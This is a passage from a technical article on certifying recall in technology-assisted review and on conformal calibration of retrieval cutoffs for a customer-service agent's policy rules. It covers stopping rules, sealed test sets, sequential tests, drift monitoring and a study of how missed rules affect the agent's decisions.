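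A sample can by chance contain documents that the software finds early, which makes recall look higher than it is and stops the review too soon. If the sample makes recall look too low, the review continues. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) proved in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this asymmetry can leave average recall at the stopping point below the target.

Their proof uses a collection of N documents that are all relevant, with a recall target of 50 percent. The manager samples n of them, where n is an even number, and PET ends the review when it has reached half of the sample. The sampled documents divide the reading order into n + 1 stretches with the same average length. When the review stops, it has covered n/2 of these stretches, so its expected recall is

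½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N.

This is below 50 percent unless the sample contains the whole collection. For a large collection, it is 45.5 percent with a sample of 10 and 49.5 percent with a sample of 100.

The average shortfall is small when the sample is reasonably large, but a single review can fall much further short. If the target is 80 percent and the sample contains 50 relevant documents, PET stops at the 40th. Expected recall is then 78.4 percent, but 58 percent of reviews would stop before reaching 80 percent. Most of these failures would occur even without sequential bias, because PET leaves no margin for sampling error. Yang and colleagues point out that a rule that stops at an unbiased point estimate could still miss its target half the time.

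### Repeated elusion tests and the countdown rule

Other teams wait until the software seems to have run out of relevant documents, then sample the unread ones. Under an accept-on-zero rule, the review ends if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise the team uses the sample to train the software further, continues the review and tests again later. Lewis and colleagues show that this is another form of PET. Although each test uses new documents, it gives the review another chance to pass by luck. If recall stays just below the target through five tests, there is a 23 percent chance that the review wrongly passes at least one.

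Good reviews often fail the test, so teams may be tempted to repeat it. Dimm warns that they can't simply do so, and may have to accept a failed result even when their search was adequate.

Under the countdown rule, the team uses a single sample taken at the start to estimate how many relevant documents the collection contains, then stops when it has found the target share of that estimate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant, the target is 90 percent, and the team samples 1,000 documents. On average, ten of the sampled documents will be relevant. If only eight are, the team estimates a total of 800 and stops at 720, which is 72 percent recall. If 12 are, it estimates 1,200 and needs to find 1,080 before stopping, which is impossible because only 1,000 exist. The sample will contain eight or fewer relevant documents about a third of the time, and 12 or more about a third of the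 time.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) likewise notes that an estimate only slightly too high can leave a team with no savings. The shop would make the same mistake if it took the number of applicable pairs from an old sample and loosened its retriever until it found 95 percent of that number.

### Choosing the stopping point in advance

Lewis and colleagues remove the bias with the quantile binomial confidence bound rule (QBCB), which determines in advance how many of the sampled documents the review must find. For a recall target of 80 percent, the reasoning is as follows:

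1. If the review continued to the end, it would find every relevant document in some order. Recall reaches 80 percent at a particular point in that order, the 0.8 quantile. Nobody knows where this point is, but it doesn't depend on which documents are in the sample.
2. Before the review, the manager draws a random sample of r relevant documents. Each has about an 80 percent chance of coming before the 80 percent point, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution.
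3. The review will stop when it finds the jth sampled document. This is too early only if at least j sampled documents come before the 80 percent point.
4. The manager therefore picks the smallest j for which this has a probability of at most 5 percent.

For any recall target t and error rate α, j is the smallest number that satisfies

Σ C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 1 − α, summed over k from 0 to j − 1.

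With 14 relevant documents in the sample, the review has to find all 14. The chance that all of them come before the 80 percent point is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent. Thirteen would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5 percent. The table gives other combinations for 95 percent confidence.

| Recall target | Relevant documents in the sample | Stop after finding |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14 |
| 80% | 22 | 21 |
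| 80% | 50 | 45 |
| 80% | 158 | 135 |
| 95% | 59 | 59 |
| 99% | 299 | 299 |

The manager can check progress after every document, because j depends only on the sample size, the target and the confidence level. In the review with 50 sampled documents, PET would have stopped at the 40th instead of the 45th. Waiting for the 45th reduces the chance of stopping too early from 58 percent to less than 5 percent.

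Lewis and colleagues also propose the quantile point estimate threshold rule (QPET) for teams that want a point estimate without a confidence level. It estimates the 80 percent point by interpolating between two neighbouring documents in the sample. With ten sampled documents, it needs the positions of the eighth and ninth, so it stops at the ninth, while PET would stop at the eighth. In 38 percent of cases, the review would still end before reaching 80 percent recall, so QPET can't replace QBCB when a team needs a guarantee.

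Cormack and Grossman had earlier proposed the Target rule, under which the review stops once it has found all of ten randomly chosen relevant documents. They proved that this gives at least 70 percent recall with 95 percent confidence. Lewis and colleagues show that the rule is QBCB with r and j both equal to ten, and that it guarantees slightly more than 74 percent recall. Nine documents would be enough for 70 percent. But the Target rule doesn't let a team choose another recall target, and it is vulnerable to labelling errors. If one of the ten documents was wrongly labelled relevant, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the reviewers will have to read almost everything to reach it.

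### Why a larger sample can cost less

Lewis and colleagues found that sampling fewer relevant documents usually increases the total work, even though the sample itself takes less work to collect, because the review tends to continue far past its recall target. With a target of 80 percent, expected recall at the stopping point is about 93 percent for a sample of 14 relevant documents and about 85 percent for a sample of 158. The last relevant documents are usually the hardest to find, so each extra percentage point of recall takes more reading than the one before.

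The test covered nine categories of Reuters news articles, with 100 samples of each size. One category was common but hard to classify, with about 3 percent of the articles relevant. In the worst case with 14 sampled documents, the review took about 152,000 document readings in a collection of roughly 161,000. A sample of 129 relevant documents required the fewest readings in the worst case, even though finding them meant labelling thousands of irrelevant articles.

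The smallest sample required the least labeling overall for articles about Algeria. These were rare, so including each one in the sample meant labeling about 410 irrelevant articles. The software found all the Algeria articles within 6,400 articles, so stopping earlier would have saved little labeling.

Small changes in sample size also matter. For most categories, a sample of 21 documents was worse than one of 14 because the review still has to find every sampled document. A sample of 22 was better because the review can miss one.

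When a retriever exceeds its recall target by a wide margin, the extra rules make the prompt longer in every conversation. A shop that certifies 80 percent recall with only 14 applicable pairs might have to return far more rules than it needs. The shop therefore has a stronger reason to use a large sample than a lawyer, who does the extra reading only once.

### Stopping rules without a guarantee

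Many reviews use rules of thumb that need no random sample. A common one stops after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row, but *Using Chao's Estimator* says this often either gives low recall or saves little work. The knee method stops when relevant documents turn up much less often than before. According to Yang and colleagues, another rule stops after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. The 2,399 comes from a popular sample size for estimating elusion and has no particular connection with a recall target.

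Yang and colleagues propose estimating recall from the probabilities that the software assigns to the unread documents. This needs no extra labels and did well in their tests, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a retriever gives the battery rule a low score whenever a customer writes "bulging", the estimate would leave out those misses.

More recent methods use past reviews to learn when to stop. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) trains a single model to handle several recall targets. With a target of 80 percent, the model stopped after 4.5 percent of the documents in one set of medical reviews and achieved an average recall of 87 percent. But 30 percent of those reviews fell short of the target, so a high average doesn't guarantee that any particular review met it.

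Two papers from 2026 drop the recall target. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) consider reviews that ask whether a medical test is accurate enough to use. One of their rules stops the search when the 95 percent interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely above or below the required level. When the question was whether a test detects at least 75 percent of cases, the rule found only 42 percent of the relevant studies on average, but led to the same answer as the full evidence 93 percent of the time. The rule checks an ordinary interval after each new study, so it also has a problem with repeated looks.

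*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes rules under which the reader continues only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the cost of reading the next document. In a patent search, where one earlier invention is enough to reject an application, the simplest version read an average of 3.4 documents and made the right decision 89 percent of the time. QBCB read 2,148 documents and was always right, but it scored poorly because reading that many cost several times more than a correct decision was worth.

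Neither approach suits a policy system well. One earlier invention is enough to settle a patent question, but a policy system that finds a rule permitting a refund still has to check whether an exception forbids it.

### Tuning a retriever against one test set

A policy team is likely to run into sequential bias while improving its retriever. Suppose the shop's retriever has 90 percent recall and misses six of the 59 applicable pairs in a test. The engineers read the six conversations, add the customers' wording to the relevant rules and run the test again. The retriever now finds all 59 pairs, which would certify 95 percent recall if this were a single test on pairs the engineers hadn't used to revise the rules.

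If those six phrasings account for a tenth of all misses in real conversations, true recall has risen only to 91 percent, and the retriever would have a 0.4 percent chance of passing on a new sample of 59 applicable pairs. The engineers did nothing wrong by fixing the misses, but once they had used the test set to decide what to fix, it could no longer give an unbiased measure of recall.

Every certificate in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) is valid only if nobody uses the certification labels to build, tune or choose the retriever. Even a bare "pass" or "fail" gives the engineers information, so a retriever redesigned after a failure needs new certification labels.

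The shop can follow this rule without slowing its engineers down. It draws one large random sample, labels it and divides it at random into a development set and several sealed sets. The engineers can use the development set as often as they like. When they are satisfied, they write down the pass mark and freeze everything that affects selection, including the embedding model, the wording of the rules and the number of rules returned. The shop opens a sealed set only after that, and uses it once. If the retriever fails, the shop adds that set to the development data. If any frozen part later changes, such as when a supplier provides a new embedding model, the certificate no longer covers the system in use.

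**Changing only the cutoff.** The shop can safely try several cutoffs on one sealed set if the ranking of the rules stays the same. Suppose it considers returning 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 rules and picks the smallest number at which the retriever finds all 59 applicable pairs. Each larger cutoff returns every rule that the smaller ones do, so the shop can choose an inadequate cutoff only if the largest inadequate one finds all 59 pairs. The probability of that is less than 5 percent, however many cutoffs the shop tries. This is QBCB applied to a ranking. Conformal calibration, a general method for setting cutoffs from labelled examples, uses a similar argument.

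When each cutoff has its own sample, the order of the tests matters. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the error stays at 5 percent if the shop starts with the largest cutoff, works down until the first failure and keeps the last cutoff that passed. If it started with the smallest and worked up, every inadequate cutoff would have its own chance of passing by luck.

### Planning for more than one look

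Sealed sets alone don't solve the problem of the ten weak retrievers, because each of those already had a separate test. The shop also has to limit the total chance of error over all its attempts. The simplest way is to set a maximum number of attempts and divide the 5 percent equally among them. The table shows how much testing this requires for a target of 95 percent recall with no misses allowed.

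| Attempts planned | Applicable pairs per attempt | Random pairs to label per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 18,700 |
| 3 | 80 | 25,300 |
| 10 | 104 | 32,900 |

Planning for ten attempts instead of one doesn't double the size of each test. If the shop wants to compare ten finished retrievers, it can test them all on the same 104 applicable pairs. It needs a new sample for each attempt only if it redesigns the retriever between attempts. A shop that doesn't know how many attempts it will need could allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on the first attempt and 1.25 percent on the second, halving it each time. The first three tests would then need 72, 86 and 99 applicable pairs, and each further test would need about 14 more than the one before.

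The shop may also want to check one retriever's results during labelling, so that it can stop early if they are clear. Dimm designed a test for this that allows up to five checks. The limits below are for a dividing line of 90 percent recall.

| Applicable pairs labelled | Reject if the retriever found | Accept if the retriever found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 or fewer | 25 |
| 50 | 43 or fewer | 49 or more |
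| 100 | 88 or fewer | 94 or more |
| 200 | 181 or fewer | 183 or more |
| 400 | 360 or fewer | 361 or more |

If the result falls between the two limits, the shop labels more pairs and moves to the next row. Dimm set the limits so that, across all five looks combined, the chance of accepting a system with recall below 85 percent is at most 2.5 percent, and so is the chance of rejecting one with recall above 95 percent. At a true recall of 95 percent, the test needs 93 applicable pairs on average, compared with 400 for an ordinary estimate.

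The shop can't use the same labels to estimate recall afterwards. A retriever accepted at the first look has found 25 of 25, but the test stopped there because the result was so good. The shop can report only that the retriever passed and what the test guarantees.

Some teams will want to watch results continuously. Without a correction, this is risky because any retriever that sometimes succeeds will eventually have a long run of successes. One with exactly 95 percent recall would find 59 applicable pairs in a row after about 390 pairs on average, so a dashboard set to certify a retriever after such a run would eventually certify this one.

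Statisticians have developed tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees (2026)*, a review of statistical practice, explains such a test as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false. The shop could start with one unit of money and bet against the hypothesis that recall is 95 percent or lower. It multiplies its money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, each time the retriever finds an applicable pair, and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, each time the retriever misses one. If recall is exactly 95 percent, the shop breaks even on average, and if recall is lower, it loses money on average.

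The shop certifies the retriever if its money ever reaches 20 units, which is 1 divided by the 5 percent error rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that this keeps the error rate at 5 percent no matter when the shop checks the results or how it decides to stop. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), this kind of bet is equivalent to an older sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald, without the part that accepts the hypothesis.

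With no misses, the shop reaches 20 units after 73 applicable pairs, compared with 59 in the fixed test. With one miss, it needs 113, compared with 93 in a fixed test that allows one miss. In return, the shop can continue after a miss without having planned for it. A retriever with 99 percent recall would pass after about 120 applicable pairs on average. One with 97 percent might never pass, because the bets are sized for very high recall. To pass a retriever like that, the shop would have to choose smaller bets before starting the test.

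The bet applies to one frozen retriever. If the engineers change it, the shop has to start again with one unit. Each restart is a new attempt, so it needs its own share of the 5 percent.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the labelling that any valid test needs, whatever its stopping rule and even if it chooses each pair based on earlier labels. Suppose the shop wants to certify 95 percent recall by labelling some of its 9.8 million unreturned pairs, and wants a perfect retriever to pass at least 95 percent of the time. When the retriever is perfect, any such test must label at least 5,600 unreturned pairs on average, compared with 18,600 for the simple test that allows no misses. To go lower, the shop would need reliable information about where misses can't occur, such as correct scope tags.

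## Setting a retrieval cutoff with a guaranteed miss rate

Most of the tests so far check whether a finished retriever's recall is high enough. Conformal calibration instead starts from the miss rate the shop will accept and uses labelled situations to determine how many rules the retriever must return. It works with any retriever, but a poor one has to return more rules to stay within that miss rate.

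### Conformal risk control

The version that suits rule retrieval best comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. The shop draws n random situations in which at least one rule applies and labels every rule for each of them. If the retriever returns its k highest-ranked rules, the loss for situation i is the share of applicable rules it misses:

Lᵢ(k) = 1 − |Aᵢ ∩ Sᵢ(k)| / |Aᵢ|.

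This loss never rises as k grows. For a limit α, the shop picks the smallest k that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × average loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected share of applicable rules missed in the next situation is then at most α. The method works the same way for a score cutoff, where the retriever returns every rule that scores above a threshold.

With 200 situations and a limit of 5 percent, the average loss can be at most (0.05 × 201 − 1) / 200, or about 4.5 percent. Suppose the shop considers four cutoffs:

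| Rules returned | Average share missed in the 200 situations |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9.8% |
| 30 | 6.1% |
| 40 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 4.2% |

It has to return 50 rules, because 4.8 percent is below the limit but not far enough below.

To see why the formula works, imagine that the shop could also see the next situation and chose the smallest cutoff at which the average loss over all 201 was at most 5 percent. If the next situation is equally likely to be any of the 201, its expected loss is that average. The shop can't see the next situation, so the formula assumes its loss is 1, the worst possible. This assumption can only make the cutoff looser, and a looser cutoff never misses more rules.

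The correction matters most in small samples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared an uncorrected cutoff with a conformal one, using a 90 percent target. With 25 labelled examples, the uncorrected cutoff reached 85 percent and the conformal cutoff reached 92 percent. The difference disappeared at about 200 examples.

With fewer than 19 labeled situations, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 5 percent, so the shop would have to return every rule in the store. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 situations. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that, with so few labels, any deterministic method that guarantees the limit for every kind of data must return everything, even when the sample contains no misses.

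The method also requires that the loosest setting keep the loss within the limit. Returning all 1,000 rules does this, but a system that prunes the store first may have no such setting, because a later cutoff can't restore pruned rules.

### An average or a high-confidence guarantee

The 5 percent limit is an average over all the samples of 200 situations the shop could have drawn, so the cutoff from its actual sample may exceed that limit. Suppose the shop counts a situation as a failure if the retriever misses any applicable rule, so that the loss is always 0 or 1. The true failure rate could then be above 5 percent for as many as 45 percent of samples, and above 7 percent for 10 percent of them.

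Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a stronger guarantee. With a chosen confidence, such as 90 percent, the true miss rate of the selected cutoff is at most α. For each cutoff, the method tests the hypothesis that the miss rate is above α. If the average loss R in the sample is below α, the p-value is the smaller of

exp(−n × [R ln(R/α) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − α))]) and e × P(X ≤ ⌈nR⌉),

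where X is the number of misses in n independent trials that each miss with probability α. The shop then tests the cutoffs from the loosest down, as in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's descending test, and keeps the last one that passes.

With 200 situations, a 5 percent limit and 90 percent confidence, the average loss in the sample can be at most about 2.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for conformal risk control. None of the four cutoffs in the table would meet the 2.1 percent maximum. With 2,000 situations, the two maximums would rise to about 4.1 and 4.95 percent, so labeling more situations allows a shorter prompt as well as more certainty.

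Learn Then Test also works for losses that don't always fall as the cutoff loosens. This matters if the shop wants to limit wrong decisions instead of missed rules, because extra passages made the smaller model in Sun and colleagues' experiment perform worse. Conformal risk control can fail badly for such losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct examples where the expected loss is almost the maximum possible, whatever limit is set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal risk control to cases where one extra example has little effect on the choice of cutoff.

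### Rules and situations that the average hides

Neither method limits the miss rate for a particular rule. Suppose every situation has five applicable rules, and one rule applies in a quarter of situations. If the retriever never returns that rule, the average loss rises by 0.25 × 1/5, or 5 percentage points. The retriever could meet a 5 percent limit while missing that rule every time, provided it missed nothing else.

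A limit on the average error rate can allow a much higher rate in some cases, even when the limit is guaranteed with high probability. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested software that uses video to check whether surgeons have a safe view of the anatomy. When the overall rate of false confirmations was limited to 10 percent, the actual rate was almost exactly 10 percent overall, but 17 to 21 percent for videos on which experts disagreed. Guaranteeing the overall limit with high probability left the rate for disputed videos at 17 to 18 percent. Giving false confirmations of disputed videos 5 or 11 times the weight of others left it at 16 to 19 percent.

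Certifying the disputed videos separately solved the problem, but for one of the two scoring models it cut the share of safe views that the software confirmed in time from 33 to 11 percent. The equivalent drawback for a retriever is a longer list of rules.

An average limit also allows the retriever to miss every applicable rule in 5 percent of situations. If the shop wants complete sets of rules, it can use the 0-or-1 loss, which limits the share of situations with any miss. With 200 situations and a 5 percent limit, the retriever may miss rules in at most nine situations.

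### Separate limits for groups of rules

The shop can protect its most serious rules by calibrating a separate score cutoff for them as a group. For example, it might give 50 rules a looser cutoff than the other 950. Aldirawi and Guo prove that this keeps the expected loss within the limit for each group, provided each cutoff is calibrated on that group's own labelled cases.

The shop could instead keep a single cutoff and set two limits, such as 5 percent for all rules and 1 percent for the serious ones. It would calculate a cutoff for each limit and use the looser one. This is simpler, but the looser cutoff also brings in many harmless rules.

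Both approaches need enough labelled cases from the serious group. If at least one of the 50 rules applies in 4 percent of situations, the numbers are:

| Labelled cases from the group | Random situations needed |
|---|---|
| 19, the minimum for a 5% limit | 475 |
| 99, the minimum for a 1% limit | 2,475 |
| 200 | 5,000 |

At the two minimums, the retriever must not miss a single serious rule, so the shop would want more cases. Labellers do have less to judge in each situation, because they can ignore the other 950 rules. A group containing only the battery rule, which applies in 1 percent of situations, would need at least 1,900 situations for a 5 percent limit. The shop could write test cases instead, but the limit would then hold only for situations like the ones it wrote.

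Groups can also overlap, as when a situation involves a shipment, a minor and a damaged product. Ten such features can produce 1,024 combinations, most with almost no data. Aldirawi and Guo therefore calibrate each of the ten groups separately, rather than each combination, and return everything that any group's cutoff lets through. The limits still hold, though the system may return more than it needs to. Calibrating the combined output directly sometimes gives smaller sets and sometimes larger ones.

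*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) pulls each small group's cutoff towards the overall one, which makes the group's cutoff less erratic. But the adjusted cutoff no longer has an exact guarantee for the group. For a battery rule with only a few examples, the adjusted cutoff would be close to the ordinary cutoff that the shop was trying to improve on.

### Miss rates in retrieval experiments

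*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to the documents that language models read. It splits retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and calibrates a score cutoff that should keep a chosen share of the relevant snippets. The cutoffs met their targets, from 60 to 95 percent, on two collections. On one collection, with a 90 percent target, a cutoff on embedding similarity removed 35 percent of the text, and a cutoff on GPT-4o's relevance ratings removed 58 percent. Keeping the top 30 snippets for every question removed 30 percent of the text but kept only 76 percent of the relevant snippets.

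A score cutoff can keep many snippets for one question and few for another, which probably explains much of its advantage over keeping a fixed number. A policy system could benefit similarly if some situations have two applicable rules and others have twenty. A language model produced the relevance labels, and people checked only a tenth of them, so the achieved rates hold for relevance as the model labeled it.

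Two later experiments report how many passages the system returned. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) looked for passages that support a claim, using the fact-checking datasets VitaminC and FEVER. In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) used 97 search queries from TREC, with 40 for calibration in each trial.

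| Experiment | What counts as a miss | Limit | Miss rate | Passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Cardei, VitaminC | No supporting passage returned | 10% | 7.9% | 3.3 |
| Jenkins and Cardei, VitaminC | Any supporting passage missing | 10% | 8.4% | 8.3 |
| Jenkins and Cardei, FEVER | No supporting passage returned | 10% | 16.7% | 0.6 |
| Jenkins and Cardei, FEVER | Any supporting passage missing | 10% | 12.1% | 1.1 |
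| Yu and colleagues, TREC | No relevant passage returned | 20% | 18.4% | 10.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, TREC | No relevant passage returned | 10% | 10.2% | 16.8 |

The second definition of a miss is the one that matters for rules. On VitaminC, the cutoff that nearly always returned at least one supporting passage returned all of them for only 46 percent of claims. Raising that share to 92 percent took two and a half times as many passages. A developer who reads that a conformal retriever has "90 percent coverage" therefore needs to know whether that means at least one relevant item or all of them.

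Yu and colleagues also reduced the number of labels needed. Their method checks the top-ranked passage for every query, then the second, and so on, stopping once further labels can't change the cutoff. At the 20 percent limit, it needed 174 labels instead of 265 and gave the same cutoff. But this saving depends on needing only one relevant passage. To confirm that a retriever has returned every applicable rule, someone still has to check the rules further down the list.

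In a small trial of a complete system, Jenkins and Cardei found that the initial search returned no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims. The guarantee doesn't cover such claims, because the cutoff only filters the passages the search returned.

### What breaks the guarantee

Miss rates on FEVER exceeded their limits even though Jenkins and Cardei calibrated and tested on the same dataset. They had taken the calibration and test claims in the dataset's original order, and different parts of the dataset may cover different Wikipedia pages. When they shuffled the claims first, the rate of finding no supporting passage fell from 16.7 to 11.4 percent. Without shuffling, using separate cutoffs for groups of pages reduced the rate to 13.1 percent, but they chose this fix after seeing the problem.

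The guarantee of conformal risk control depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration situations and the next one is equally likely. Situations drawn independently at random from an unchanging stream are exchangeable, and Learn Then Test assumes such draws. Real policy systems violate exchangeability in several ways.

A new embedding model gives every rule a new score, so a cutoff of 0.7 no longer means the same thing. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) replaced the model in a question-answering system with a weaker one and set a limit of 10 percent on missed correct answers. The new model missed 16.4 percent with a cutoff based on the old model's scores, and 9.9 percent after fresh calibration. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that fine-tuning a language model can make its cutoffs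 unreliable before its accuracy falls. Rewording a rule also changes its score, and may change when it applies.

A cutoff set on one group of users may have a different miss rate on another. When Jenkins and Cardei used a FEVER cutoff on VitaminC, it missed 22 percent instead of 10. A VitaminC cutoff used on FEVER missed only 6.5 percent, so a shift can also make a cutoff too cautious. A small shift does limited damage. If 3 percent of next month's situations are of a new kind and the retriever misses every rule that applies to them, the expected miss rate rises from 5 percent to at most about 8 percent.

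When only the mix of situations changes, the shop can reweight its calibration data. Suppose returns go from 20 to 40 percent of conversations after a holiday. Each return in the calibration sample then counts twice, and every other situation counts 0.75 times. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and each kind of situation is otherwise unchanged. Reweighting can't account for a kind of situation that is missing from the sample.

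**Deliberate rewording.** Customers who want a refund may try different phrasings until one works. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested four language models under pressure to conform. At a 10 percent error limit, calibration on ordinary questions failed for three of them. Reweighting did not help because the questions themselves were the same. Calibrating on conversations with similar pressure restored coverage to 90 percent.

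The shop could write several evasive versions of each calibration situation and use the one with the highest loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then also covers the worst version of a new situation. But it covers only the kinds of rewording the shop included, and someone looking for a gap will try others.

If the retriever misses the rule that tells the agent to ask why a customer is cancelling, the rest of the conversation goes differently. Turns within a conversation are therefore not independent, and changing the cutoff changes which situations come up later. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026), a robotics paper, handles dependent steps by giving each episode the score of its worst step. The shop could likewise score each conversation by its worst turn. The paper claims no guarantee for its own cutoff because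 the researchers had inspected the 20 calibration episodes during development.

Even if the shop scores whole conversations, a looser cutoff might send a conversation down a path on which the retriever misses more, so the loss may no longer fall steadily as the cutoff loosens. The shop would then need Learn Then Test, with new conversations run at each cutoff. If it calibrates each stage of a conversation separately, it also needs more data for the later stages. If only a fifth of conversations reach a stage, the shop needs at least 95 conversations to get 19 examples of it. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) derives such minimums for systems in which each stage depends on earlier selections.

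### Recalibration and monitoring

Recalibrating is often cheaper than calibrating for the first time, because whether a rule applies doesn't depend on the retriever.

| Change | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|
| New embedding model | Rank the rules again for the labelled situations |
| One rule added or reworded | Label that rule in each situation, then rank again |
| Different mix of known situations | Reweight the sample or draw a new one |
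| New kinds of situation or evasion | Draw and label new situations |
| Different behaviour by the agent | Collect and label new conversations |

With 200 labelled situations, adding a rule takes only 200 new labels. Reusing old labels is safe only if nobody used them to choose or tune the new retriever. Dubey and Huo are stricter and require the operator to choose the new configuration before drawing fresh calibration data. They also require all attempts to share one error budget, like the shop's planned attempts in the previous section.

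The shop won't know about some changes, so it also has to keep labelling a small random sample of current situations. Repeated testing is a problem here too. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that an ordinary test run daily at the 5 percent level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a test that remains valid under constant checking. It raises an alarm when a running lower bound on the current miss rate exceeds an upper bound on the original miss rate by more than a set tolerance. Other monitors, such as *WATCH* (2025), measure how unusual new cases are relative to the calibration data. Dubey and Huo warn that tests for any change in the scores can raise alarms about changes that cause no extra misses.

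Their own monitor uses a bet like the one in the previous section, but reversed, so the shop wins money when the retriever misses too much. Suppose the shop calibrated for complete sets, using 200 situations and a 5 percent limit. It can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is at most 7.7 percent, so the monitor should test against that rate. Testing against 5 percent could raise an alarm even if the retriever had never changed.

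The shop starts with one unit of money and labels a few random situations each day. It multiplies its money by 1.95 when the retriever missed an applicable rule and by 0.92 when the retriever missed none. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 percent, with 5 percent allowed for the bet and 5 percent for the calibration.

If the failure rate jumped to 15 percent, the alarm would come after about 110 situations on average, or 11 days at ten situations a day. If the rate rose only to 10 percent, these bets might never raise an alarm, and the shop would need smaller bets and many more labels. In replayed data, Dubey and Huo's monitor detected all 210 harmful changes within 5,000 questions and raised no alarm in 222 harmless or unchanged cases. But their questions had known answers, while the shop has to judge up to 1,000 rules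 for every situation it checks.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to this kind of monitoring, which can reduce the number of human labels needed. After an alarm, the shop can start returning more rules before it knows the cause.

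## Whether a missed rule changes the decision

A conformal cutoff limits how many rules the retriever misses, but not every miss leads to a wrong decision. The agent may have learned in training that people shouldn't post swollen batteries, and refuse to send the label without seeing the shop's rule. It may also see the rule and send the label anyway. The shop therefore needs to know how closely recall tracks the agent's decisions.

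### A retriever with 7 percent recall

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, tested whether a missed rule changes the decision, using customer-service conversations from τ-bench. For each decision, the retriever had to find the one statement that counts as the governing rule, called the gold rule, among 122 statements for the airline or 51 for a retail shop. These statements, called assertions, come from τ-bench, where they were written for individual tasks. Some are rules, such as not offering compensation unless the customer asks, and others are facts about one booking.

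Four retrievers put the gold rule in their top five for 18 to 24 percent of the airline cases and 55 to 60 percent of the retail cases. The best results for the top ten were 36 percent for airline and 72 percent for retail. Much of the gap between airline and retail comes from the number of candidates, because the gold rule typically ranked about a tenth of the way down the list in both. Expanding the query or reranking the results raised airline recall to at most 38 percent in the top five and 50 percent in the top ten. In a separate set of 85 airline decisions, the top-ranked assertion was the gold rule in six, or 7 percent.

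The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to judge whether an agent's next action may go ahead, needs more verification or should be refused. During training, the model always saw the gold rule. For the test, they changed only the line that contained the rule.

They scored the results by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three types of decision. For one type, such as "refuse", F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the classifier's refusals that are right and R is the share of the necessary refusals that it makes. A perfect classifier has a macro-F1 of 1.

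| Rule in the input | Macro-F1 | 95% interval for the difference from the gold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gold rule | 0.60 | – |
| Top-ranked retrieved assertion | 0.58 | −0.23 to +0.21 |
| Random other assertion | 0.32 | −0.54 to −0.02 |
| None | 0.21 | −0.65 to −0.10 |

The classifier did nearly as well with the retriever's assertions, which were almost always wrong, as it did with the right ones. An earlier, indirect estimate had suggested that wrong assertions would hurt performance more. For that estimate, the researchers used a simpler classifier and supplied the gold rule in only some of the cases. Their method reliably beat reading the raw transcript only when they supplied the gold rule in at least 75 percent of cases.

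### Why the misses did so little visible damage

One explanation is that a different assertion can support the same decision. An annotator compared each top-ranked assertion with the gold rule:

| Correct decision | Cases | Gold rule in top five | Top-ranked: gold rule | Top-ranked: sufficient substitute | Top-ranked: partly relevant | Top-ranked: inapplicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 24 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
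| Verify | 43 | 5% | 2 | 0 | 4 | 37 |
| Refuse | 18 | 50% | 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

When the correct decision was to refuse, the top-ranked assertion was the gold rule or a good substitute in 14 of 18 cases. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein suggest that prohibitions are easier to find because their wording is more distinctive. The result is encouraging because missing a prohibition is often the most harmful kind of miss. But all ten substitutes come from only two tasks, both about refusing to cancel a booking, and the annotator knew the correct decision when judging them.

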